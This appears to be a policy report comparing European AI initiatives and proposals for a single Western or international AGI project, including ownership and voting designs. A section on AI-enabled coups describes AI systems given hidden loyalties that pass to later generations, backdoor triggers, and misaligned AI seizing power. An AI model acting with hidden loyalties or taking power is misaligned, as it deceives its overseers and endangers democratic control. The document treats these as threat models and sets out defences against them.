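Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a launch of RAISE at a Dublin summit in October 2026, almost a year after the first launch, with the same initial €107 million and more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger sum probably covers much more than RAISE, because in 2025 the Commission had promised to raise Horizon Europe's total AI spending to about that level.

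The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge was a contest to train a large European model on public supercomputers. It concentrated support on one group, the EUROPA consortium, which won in June 2026. Choosing one winner avoided splitting scarce computing time into pieces too small to be useful, but the judges had to pick an approach before anyone had tried the candidates at full scale.

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, delays that choice. Its contest starts with up to ten teams and narrows them in stages to three. The early rounds cost money, but they let the judges assess results as well as proposals.

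How much this helps depends on how well small trials identify designs that will work at scale. Suppose each of ten teams independently has a 10% chance of having such a design. Picking one team at random gives a 10% chance of success, and picking three gives 27%. If SPRIND tests all ten before choosing three finalists, and the tests always identify a good design when there is one, the chance that at least one finalist succeeds rises to 65%. If the tests can't distinguish good designs from bad ones, the chance stays at 27%, and funding the other seven teams has not improved it.

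The real figure should be between 27% and 65%. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small runs can make a design look much worse than it is, so SPRIND's judges may do well to give some weight to how fast a team's results improve with more computing power. A team that is behind in the first round could still be the best to fund at scale.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest scheme, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), comes closest to a central laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it combines public computing capacity with private investment.

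EFAI seems to have grown out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG reports that they wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind. The number of founding states has since risen from two to seven, but the timetable has slipped. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

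The laboratory will be a non-profit public-private venture. Its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper puts total initial funding at more than €1 billion, so private pledges appear to make up most of the money. At CERN, by contrast, governments pay nearly all the running costs, and a treaty commits them to continue.

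The main public contribution is computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports 100 million GPU-hours a year, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. This figure is less reliable than the €800 million, because Le Fil IA is an automated digest that took it from another news site, FrenchWeb.

The allocation of 100 million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all the time. If renting a chip cost €2 an hour, the allocation would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' average contribution of €160 million.

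If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, the year's allocation would come to about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is almost 300 times what Covenant-72B used, so EFAI could train a far larger model. Grok 4 used about three and a half times the year's allocation, so matching it on these chips would take more than three years and leave nothing for other experiments. Newer chips would shorten that time.

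The difference in money is much larger. Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that rate, it spends as much about every eight hours as EFAI receives in private funding in a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference in research budgets, because much of Alphabet's spending goes on serving customers and EFAI gets computing time in addition to its private funding. Even so, the gap is too large for EFAI to catch up by building bigger versions of the same models.

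EFAI's founders seem to have accepted this, because they have asked it to find different methods. Le Fil IA mentions new architectures, including models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change when something in it moves. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists reinforcement learning, agents, physical AI and world models as early priorities. Several of these could be useful to European manufacturers. Robot learning in particular is still short of data, and more chips alone won't fix that.

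CFG argues that a non-profit is well placed for this kind of research because it is under less pressure to release products. That seems plausible, but the laboratory will still need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Five equal research projects would each have about 2,300 chips and €32 million a year in private money. That is plenty for a university group but perhaps too little to show whether a new architecture could replace the Transformer.

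The delay makes this harder because the cost of developing frontier models is growing, by CFG's estimate, 3.5 times a year. If that continued, a frontier model that cost €1 billion in 2027 would cost about €12 billion in 2029, while EFAI's pledges would still average €160 million a year. A new method that saved computing power could change this calculation, but rivals could copy it if the laboratory published it.

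EFAI's founders have described it as an open laboratory, which would help universities and small companies use its results. It may also create companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the venture mainly as a way to foster start-ups. Under the earlier plan, the laboratory would hand over promising businesses once private investors could support them. Managers will then have to decide how much research to publish before a new company has had time to profit from it. The advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

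### What Europe has pooled so far

Europe is spending much more on computing power than on a central laboratory. In July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion in public support for at least seven very large AI data centres, called "gigafactories". McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and that the Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. EFAI's allocation would fill about 11% of one gigafactory.

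Even these gigafactories may not keep all their chips in one place, since the rules in Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) allow them to occupy several sites or cross national borders. Bidding closed less than a month before EFAI's launch, so the laboratory will almost certainly have to start on existing public computers.

| Scheme | Research | Computing power | Funding |
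|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's design | One laboratory with several bets | Pooled | Pooled |
| RAISE | Existing institutes | Shared access | Partly pooled |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | One consortium | Public time for one winner | Concentrated on one winner |
| SPRIND's contest | Up to ten teams, then three | Not pooled | One agency |
| Gigafactories | Left to their users | At least seven large centres | Public and private, by project |
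| EFAI | One laboratory | Public time pooled | Mostly private pledges, pooled |

With the private investment the Commission hopes for, the gigafactories would cost €30 billion, close to CFG's budget of €35 billion. Europe's plans are much further from CFG's design, because most of the money would build computers for many users, while the one new central laboratory would get about a thirtieth as much. A shortage of funds can't fully explain this difference. Governments may find it easier to agree on data centres, which bring construction and visible equipment to particular countries, than on a single research programme.

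Open Future (2026) found that published figures for European AI investment often mix actual spending with future commitments and political pledges. EFAI's €800 million and the gigafactories' €20 billion from private investors both include money that has only been promised. Adding all the schemes together would overstate how much money Europe has and how well its efforts are coordinated.

Membership is fragmented as well. Seven countries founded EFAI, while 19 have joined IPCEI-AI, an industrial programme with planned funding of more than €10 billion, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). EU members Spain and Sweden are not among EFAI's founders. Large companies also have their own plans. The day after EFAI's launch, eight of them, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI company Mistral, pledged to work together on AI projects, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Mistral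 and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, plan to build their own computing capacity.

Some of this variety is useful because the projects can try different approaches at the same time. EUROPA can train a large model of a familiar kind while EFAI looks for a new architecture and SPRIND's teams try their own designs. Merging them under one director would save some administrative work but probably lose much of that variety.

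The overlap is more wasteful when the schemes need the same scarce resources. EFAI and EUROPA both depend on public computing time, and they will probably try to hire some of the same researchers. A common body for allocating chips could compare the proposals, and shared test results would help it notice when two teams were accidentally repeating an experiment. The teams wouldn't have to merge for either of these, but whoever allocated the chips would have considerable power over which European projects could grow.

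## The case for and against a single Western AGI project

Europe's public laboratories would start far behind the leading companies. The United States could instead merge the leaders, putting OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their closest rivals under one management. No government has tried this, but American officials and OpenAI have taken a few steps towards it.

### What Washington and OpenAI have proposed

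In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that can only advise Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. MeriTalk reports that the proposal topped a list of 32 recommendations. According to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, the Commission favoured partnerships between government and business and gave no specific investment strategy. Despite the programme's name, it did not propose merging any companies. None of the three main AI bills before Congress two years later would create such a programme.

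President Donald Trump made the same comparison a year later in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November that describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to build one platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and automated laboratories. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order also requires the department to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. McKenzie (2025) reports for the American Institute of Physics that the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

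In practice the mission resembles Europe's RAISE more than the Manhattan Project. It pools computers and data, and most of the models it describes are specialised components. Companies can take part under agreements about data, models and patents, but they remain separate and still decide what to train. The order itself provides no money. It gave the department until 21 August 2026 to seek a first working demonstration of the platform on one problem, and until 24 November to report to the president. On that timetable, the platform should now be running.

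OpenAI made the most direct promise to reduce the number of projects. Its 2018 charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions.

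The charter doesn't specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, so it would presumably have judged its own competitor. The promise also applied only to OpenAI, so if five companies were racing and OpenAI joined one of them, four projects would remain.

OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), although the charter was still on the company's website in June. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His solution was to share the technology broadly, and "for no one to have the ring". The charter also warned against unduly concentrating power, which was always in some tension with its promise to help one project reach AGI.

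### How much time pooling would save

The main practical argument for a merger is speed, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much there is to gain. Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years it is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times what it is today. Merging *k* equal projects multiplies it by *k* at once. Each project would have reached that level alone when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, so the merger saves

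*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With four projects and fourfold growth, this is exactly one year. Faster growth makes a merger less valuable, because each project would soon reach the pooled level anyway. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at fivefold a year, which reduces the saving to about ten months.

Real projects differ in size, so the importance of a merger depends on how much it would add to the largest one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American laboratories used in December 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. The estimates are rough, and Google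 DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

The table applies the formula to these figures, with fivefold growth. It assumes a merged project would use the same share of its chips for its largest training run as the leader does now.

| What is pooled | Compute compared with the leader | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal projects | 4 times | 10 months |
| The five laboratories, at their estimated sizes | 3.5 times | 9 months |
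| The five laboratories, split between two internal teams | 1.8 times for each team | 4 months |
| The five laboratories, with no chips left for customers | 7 times | 15 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went on serving users. A government that wanted speed above all could switch those chips to research, but the project would lose its income and the public would lose its chatbots. The government could also take chips from other owners, since the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Doubling the project's computing power this way would save only another five months.

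Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, reached a similar figure, about a year, for pooling alone. They also considered a project that spent as large a share of the American economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. They calculated that it could train a model by the end of 2027 with 500 times the compute of the largest run at the time, about two years ahead of schedule. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could supply this by giving it priority over other customers.

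That two-year estimate now looks too high. A 500-fold increase takes 3.9 years at the current growth rate of fivefold a year, compared with 4.5 years at the fourfold rate in the earlier Epoch AI forecast that Berg and Ho used for comparison. Apollo-scale spending is also less exceptional than it was, because Alphabet alone planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

Merging would also take time. If the laboratories needed six months to combine their staff, software and plans, they would lose two-thirds of the nine-month saving. Their chips are also in different places. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about a quarter of what the five laboratories were using in December 2025. To train one model on the whole pool, the project would have to build a much larger site or rely on a method like DiLoCo at a scale nobody has tried. Berg and Ho add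 that very large runs need a series of smaller tests first, which must be done in order however many chips are available.

A lasting loss of new ideas would be more serious than a one-off delay. Suppose better algorithms now cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, but would only halve it if there were fewer independent teams. The merged project would fall behind by a factor of 1.5 each year, which would cancel its 3.5-fold advantage in about three years. To avoid this, its managers could keep rival teams inside the project, but as the table shows, two equal teams would save only four months each.

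Pooling therefore seems likely to bring a modest gain in speed, which poor management could easily cancel out. Some people who worry about AI would welcome a slower project because it would leave more time for safety research, but a badly run merger might slow that research too.

### Racing at home

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most detailed comparison of one project with several. They define centralising as merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They take "Western" to mean American in practice, because they expect no serious contenders outside the US and China. They examine racing among Western companies, racing with China, theft of model weights and concentration of power.

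With only one Western project, no Western company would have to rush to release a model before a competitor did. Hadshar and Davidson accept this benefit but think it may be small, because teams inside the project could still race one another and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation.

Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reason to build safer products, provided customers want them and can tell which products are safer. The last condition is hard to meet, because a customer notices when a chatbot gives bad advice but can't easily tell whether a model would behave differently if it had the chance to seize power.

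### Racing with China

If the United States were far ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous point, when AI was about to surpass people. Speeding up now might therefore allow more caution later. Hadshar and Davidson take this argument seriously, but doubt that a merger would increase the lead.

China might respond with a merger of its own. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and gains nine months by pooling, extending its lead to 21 months. If China then merged six equal developers whose computing power was also growing fivefold a year, it would gain about 13 months, cutting the American lead to eight. This assumes that China could keep buying or making chips that fast. If it couldn't, which Hadshar and Davidson accept is possible, the American merger would probably still increase the lead.

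China might also try to hold the American project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a larger lead, the US might not pause, because a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop just as it was about to win.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack first. The winner may also lose control of the system or use it to undermine democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back and races mainly because it doesn't trust the other.

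For example, suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing against a rival at 2 and holding back while the rival races at 0. Holding back is the better choice only if the country thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust wouldn't help. A single American project announced as a way to win would probably make China think American restraint less likely. A project with foreign inspectors might make China think it more likely, so the effect on China depends on more than whether the companies merge.

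### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. With several projects, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 41%. It would also have a bigger security budget and probably the help of American intelligence agencies.

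Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target. Attacks might be more serious and come earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project would have more buildings to guard and more employees whom a spy could recruit. The government could also protect several companies, or require each to meet a high security standard before it trained a powerful model.

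They conclude that a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal a model and would have even more reason to try. Stopping less capable thieves would still be a benefit, because a criminal group with a stolen model might help someone make a biological weapon. They admit that they are not security experts, and that their overall conclusion might be wrong if a government could adequately protect one project but not five.

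### Fewer centres of power

A merger would concentrate power in several ways. It would give one organisation more chips and researchers than any company has now, and it would remove the outsiders best able to notice misconduct. It would also bring the project closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, who can give much more attention to one project than to each of five.

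A single project would probably reduce public access to AI models too. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell good models soon and cheaply, because otherwise they lose customers to rivals. A monopoly that stopped selling would lose only the income. If the models became capable enough, people without access would be at a severe disadvantage in business, politics and law.

Designers could reduce these problems by limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, then having it license the models to many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. They could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. The choice of owners and voting rules would matter a great deal too. But all of this would depend on policy, which the project's leaders might be able to change once they had enough power. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that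 seemed nearly robust enough.

They therefore judge, tentatively, that centralising would do more harm than good. The benefits look modest or could turn into drawbacks, while it is much more certain that power would become more concentrated, though how much is unclear. They are more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

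### From concentrated AI to seized power

Davidson and Hadshar later examined the worst outcome in detail with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and estimate that by 2030 one company might be able to run millions of copies. They describe three ways such systems could help a small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

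Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. AI that could replace these people might be loyal to one leader or a few. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys combat robots during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff.

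An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the public while secretly working for someone else. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company who has replaced most of its researchers with AI. They could tell these systems to make the next generation loyal to them, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army might buy systems with a loyalty that no human engineer had put there or knew about. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they meet a certain trigger, though Davidson and colleagues say today's versions are basic and easy to discover.

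A few people might keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. Employees of AI companies currently use powerful models before the public does because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, a company could withdraw that access on security grounds, while its chief executive or a senior official insisted on keeping theirs. That person could then use the systems to find weaknesses in the constitution, plan a propaganda campaign or take control of other people's military robots.

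These routes reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could have them build hidden loyalties that weaker systems couldn't detect. A lead of a few months could be enough. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. That is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, the nine months saved by pooling would matter far more than the earlier calculation suggests, and so would the question of who controlled the result.

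### What competing developers would check

Rival developers would be most useful against hidden loyalties in AI systems. Finding a hidden loyalty takes expertise and AI systems about as good as those that created it. If one project were far ahead, it would have to audit itself, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the AI systems it used might have the same hidden loyalty. If several developers had similar ability, the government could pay one to examine another's models. The army could also have systems from different makers watch each other, so that a hidden loyalty in one would not affect them all.

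Competition would also make exclusive access harder to keep, because a company that held back its best model would risk losing customers to a rival that didn't. It would do less to prevent exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons, because no responsible company would sell them to the public. Davidson and colleagues want several trusted groups, such as auditors, legislators from all parties and government safety institutes, to have access to some of these abilities or oversee their use.

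Competition between AI developers would protect least against systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president could demand obedient robots in every supplier's contract, and a company that refused might lose the work to one that agreed. Competition between armies could make things worse by encouraging them to deploy robots before anyone had settled whom the robots should obey. Laws, courts and soldiers who still control enough of the weapons are probably better protection than a choice of suppliers.

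A competitive market would not remove the risk of hidden loyalties either. A company head in a close race might find it easier to justify skipping the internal checks that would expose them. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the work so that no one team controls every stage of training, and having several people review all the code. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and storing it in several places, so that anyone could later check the model for alterations. A single project could do all of this too, but there would be no comparable outside project to confirm that it had.

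### One careful project or several gambles

Supporters of a merger reply that every attempt to build AGI is risky. If each of five independent projects has a 5% chance of producing a system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If destroying is easier than defending, four safe systems may not be able to stop the fifth. It would then be better to have one project that inspected each model carefully and built the next only when it was confident.

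The number of projects is a poor measure of how many risks are taken, though. One project that trained five risky models in a row might take as many risks as five projects that trained one each. The risks also aren't independent, because companies use similar training methods, so the first of five projects may be almost as dangerous as all five together.

In the online discussion of their essay, the authors answered differently, arguing that one good project can also help all the others. It might find a reliable way to control AI, or produce clear evidence that the usual training methods lead to models that seek power. If it showed that a safe method was commercially practical, its rivals would have no excuse for not using it. With five projects, there are more chances that one of them will do this. The authors' side also conceded that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons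 capable of ending civilisation, since a single dangerous system might then do more harm than a good example could prevent.

Critics doubted that companies would give a valuable safety method to their competitors. They also argued that a good example would work only if a government then forced everyone to follow it, which they considered a form of centralisation. This second objection depends partly on what "centralised" means. For Hadshar and Davidson, development is centralised only if one project does all the large-scale training. A regulator that approved each dangerous training run would have a great deal of central control, but it could reduce the number of such runs without becoming the only owner of the technology.

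Another objection is that rivals will cut corners whatever the law says. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could limit the worst effects of racing through regulation, but admit that good regulation is hard and may not arrive. But the same government would have to run a single project well, so people who doubt it can regulate five companies should also doubt it can manage one very powerful organisation.

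The hardest objection to answer is that Hadshar and Davidson underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say they have not modelled how this risk compares with the risks of concentrated power. Their estimate could determine whether a merger is worthwhile. For example, a merger might cut the risk of AI takeover by a third but raise the risk of a human dictatorship by five percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is a mistake when the takeover risk starts at 9%, because it removes only three points, but clearly worthwhile when the risk starts at 45%, because it removes 15.

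They answer that a merger probably wouldn't reduce the risk of takeover by anything like a third, because China would race harder and regulation could achieve much of the same benefit. If that is right, even someone who expects AI to escape control has little reason to want a merger. The two dangers also overlap, because, as Davidson and colleagues note, a would-be dictator might rely on AI that only appeared to be loyal and later took power itself. A merger that made coups more likely would therefore also give misaligned AI another way to take over.

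These replies depend heavily on guesses about how China and American regulators would behave. The authors make a reasonable case against assuming that a merger would be safer, but their judgement that it would be harmful is much less well supported. That judgement would be weaker still if safety researchers found good evidence that each new project added a large and separate risk of catastrophe.

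### Is a merger coming anyway?

Some people think a single project is inevitable, so we should start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising training costs are a reason to expect fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI would earn $300 billion and cost $100 billion to develop, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue and still make a profit. American competition law also makes it difficult for the leading companies to merge without government support.

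One company might still get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, so this rule would limit the leader's advantage to about ten months. The weights would help rivals a great deal, but they would also help anyone who stole them from the rival with the weakest security.

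The American government is trying to control separate companies instead of combining them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills or draft bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

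None of the three is law, and none would create a single developer. A regulator with these powers would have considerable central control, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would keep their own models, staff and research plans. They could still examine one another's systems if the law gave them enough access.

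## Who would own and control a central AI developer

If one developer comes to dominate, somebody has to own it, choose its managers, decide who may use its models and be able to stop it. The table compares four designs. MAGIC would be a laboratory created by treaty and given a legal monopoly. "Intelsat for AGI" would be a consortium in which countries hold shares. Open Global Investment would leave a private company in charge but sell its shares worldwide. The last design would limit the central developer to pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training a model.

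| Design | Owners | Who votes | Who may use the models | Who can stop it | What would enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | No rule given | Its own researchers, while members share the results | No rule given | A treaty and controls on chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US (52%), other countries and investors | Countries, by share | Members, and other countries that follow the rules | Founding governments | Kill switches and divided weights |
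| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, by class of share | Customers, if the host government allows it | The host government | Property law and influential investors |
| Pre-training only | Left open | Left open | Rival companies, which sell to the public | Left open | A ban on all other business |

### A monopoly by treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, set out the strictest design. Governments would ban training runs above a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, except at one international laboratory. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, and member states would restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

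The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and prove them safe before building stronger ones. It would keep its computers off the internet, and its scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but would not necessarily get the models.

The limit would be hard to maintain. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computing power as the limit allows, and the participants in Covenant-72B have reached half the limit by pooling their machines. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would bring more small groups under the ban.

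The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) gives no voting rule and does not address whether the treaty it requires is politically feasible. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), describes MAGIC as a form of democratic oversight, in which research would proceed once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe and beneficial. But the leaders might disagree. With one vote per country, small states could outvote the US and China, which would be giving up the most. If each country had a veto, any one of them could block the research.

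Secrecy would make it even harder for outsiders to check a single developer's safety claims. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network would allow some independent checking but make secrets harder to keep.

### How the satellite consortium voted

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, had much more precise rules, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite network with other countries. American officials feared that otherwise the telephone company AT&T would own the network and serve mainly rich countries.

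Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement that made COMSAT the manager of a jointly owned system. Members paid for the system in proportion to their shares, and in return got satellite service, a profit on their investment and access to the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969.

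Each member's votes also depended on its share. The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the US 61.0%, the UK 8.4%, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. (Forethought gives the US share as 60.1%, probably by mistake.) Later members could take at most 17% in total, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the US would always keep just over half.

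The committee usually agreed unanimously. When it couldn't, a simple majority could decide most matters, so the US could get its way. But 14 kinds of decision needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5.

If the committee had to choose the type of satellite for the global network, supporters would need 73.5 votes (61 + 12.5). The US and the UK had only 69.4, but adding Canada and Australia would bring the total to 75.9, enough to approve the choice. If all the European members refused, the US, Canada, Australia and Japan would have only 69.5 votes, and the proposal would fail.

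After 60 days without a decision, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the US could go ahead with those three and no Europeans. It couldn't act alone or with only the UK, which had 8.4. The 60-day rule covered only some matters, such as particular contracts and launches. On others, such as the price of using the satellites, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely. The US could block any decision, whether or not the rule applied.

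American control was also temporary, because the members had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited the US to 40% of the votes and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition period. The US had accepted that its influence might weaken later in return for a quick deal and control over the early decisions.

A country close to building AGI might refuse that bargain. It might also accept the bargain and then break it, because early control could make the country too powerful for the other members to hold it to the later terms. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement in that situation.

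### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design based on this history, presented as work in progress. The project's nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which already share intelligence or are important to making chips. The US would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own shares but not vote.

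Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The US could meet the two-thirds requirement alone if companies' shares didn't count. If every share carried a vote, the US would need almost 15 percentage points from other countries. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the count left out their shares, the American 52% would become 67.5% of the votes. The requirement for the founders' separate agreement would then be the only check on the US in the voting rules. The main proposal includes that requirement, but the attached draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

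The physical safeguards might matter more. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of them consented. The US would then not have a working model even if it seized the data centres on its territory and kept the chips.

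This protection has a weak point, because someone has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines at that moment might copy it. The project would also hire one or more companies to train the models, and their engineers might know how to get around the safeguards in ways the governments had missed.

Countries outside the consortium could buy restricted access to its models and would receive part of the profits, provided they did not train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission. This threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Countries that exceeded it without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

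### Do shares give control?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping private companies in charge and letting people and governments everywhere invest in them. The model works with one company or several. In the single-company version, the host government could help the company buy its rivals. Foreign governments could own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks established property law would protect investors better than rules invented for a single project.

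Bostrom also argues that this would be less unequal than a project owned by the American government. He uses the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score 0.96. Both figures are very high, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

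Owning shares need not bring much voting power. Bostrom gives the example of a company whose Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. If such a company had 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C, the Class C holders would own 1% of the company and have about 85% of the votes. A country that bought 20% of the company in Class A shares would have 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom's figures for votes per share are only illustrative, and he would like voting rights to be widely spread, but founders selling shares would have good reason to prefer figures like these.

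Even shareholders with a large block of votes influence a company slowly. They normally elect directors once a year, and the directors choose the managers, who might decide within days to release a model. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very quickly, a great deal will depend on the values and competence of the people who happen to be in charge.

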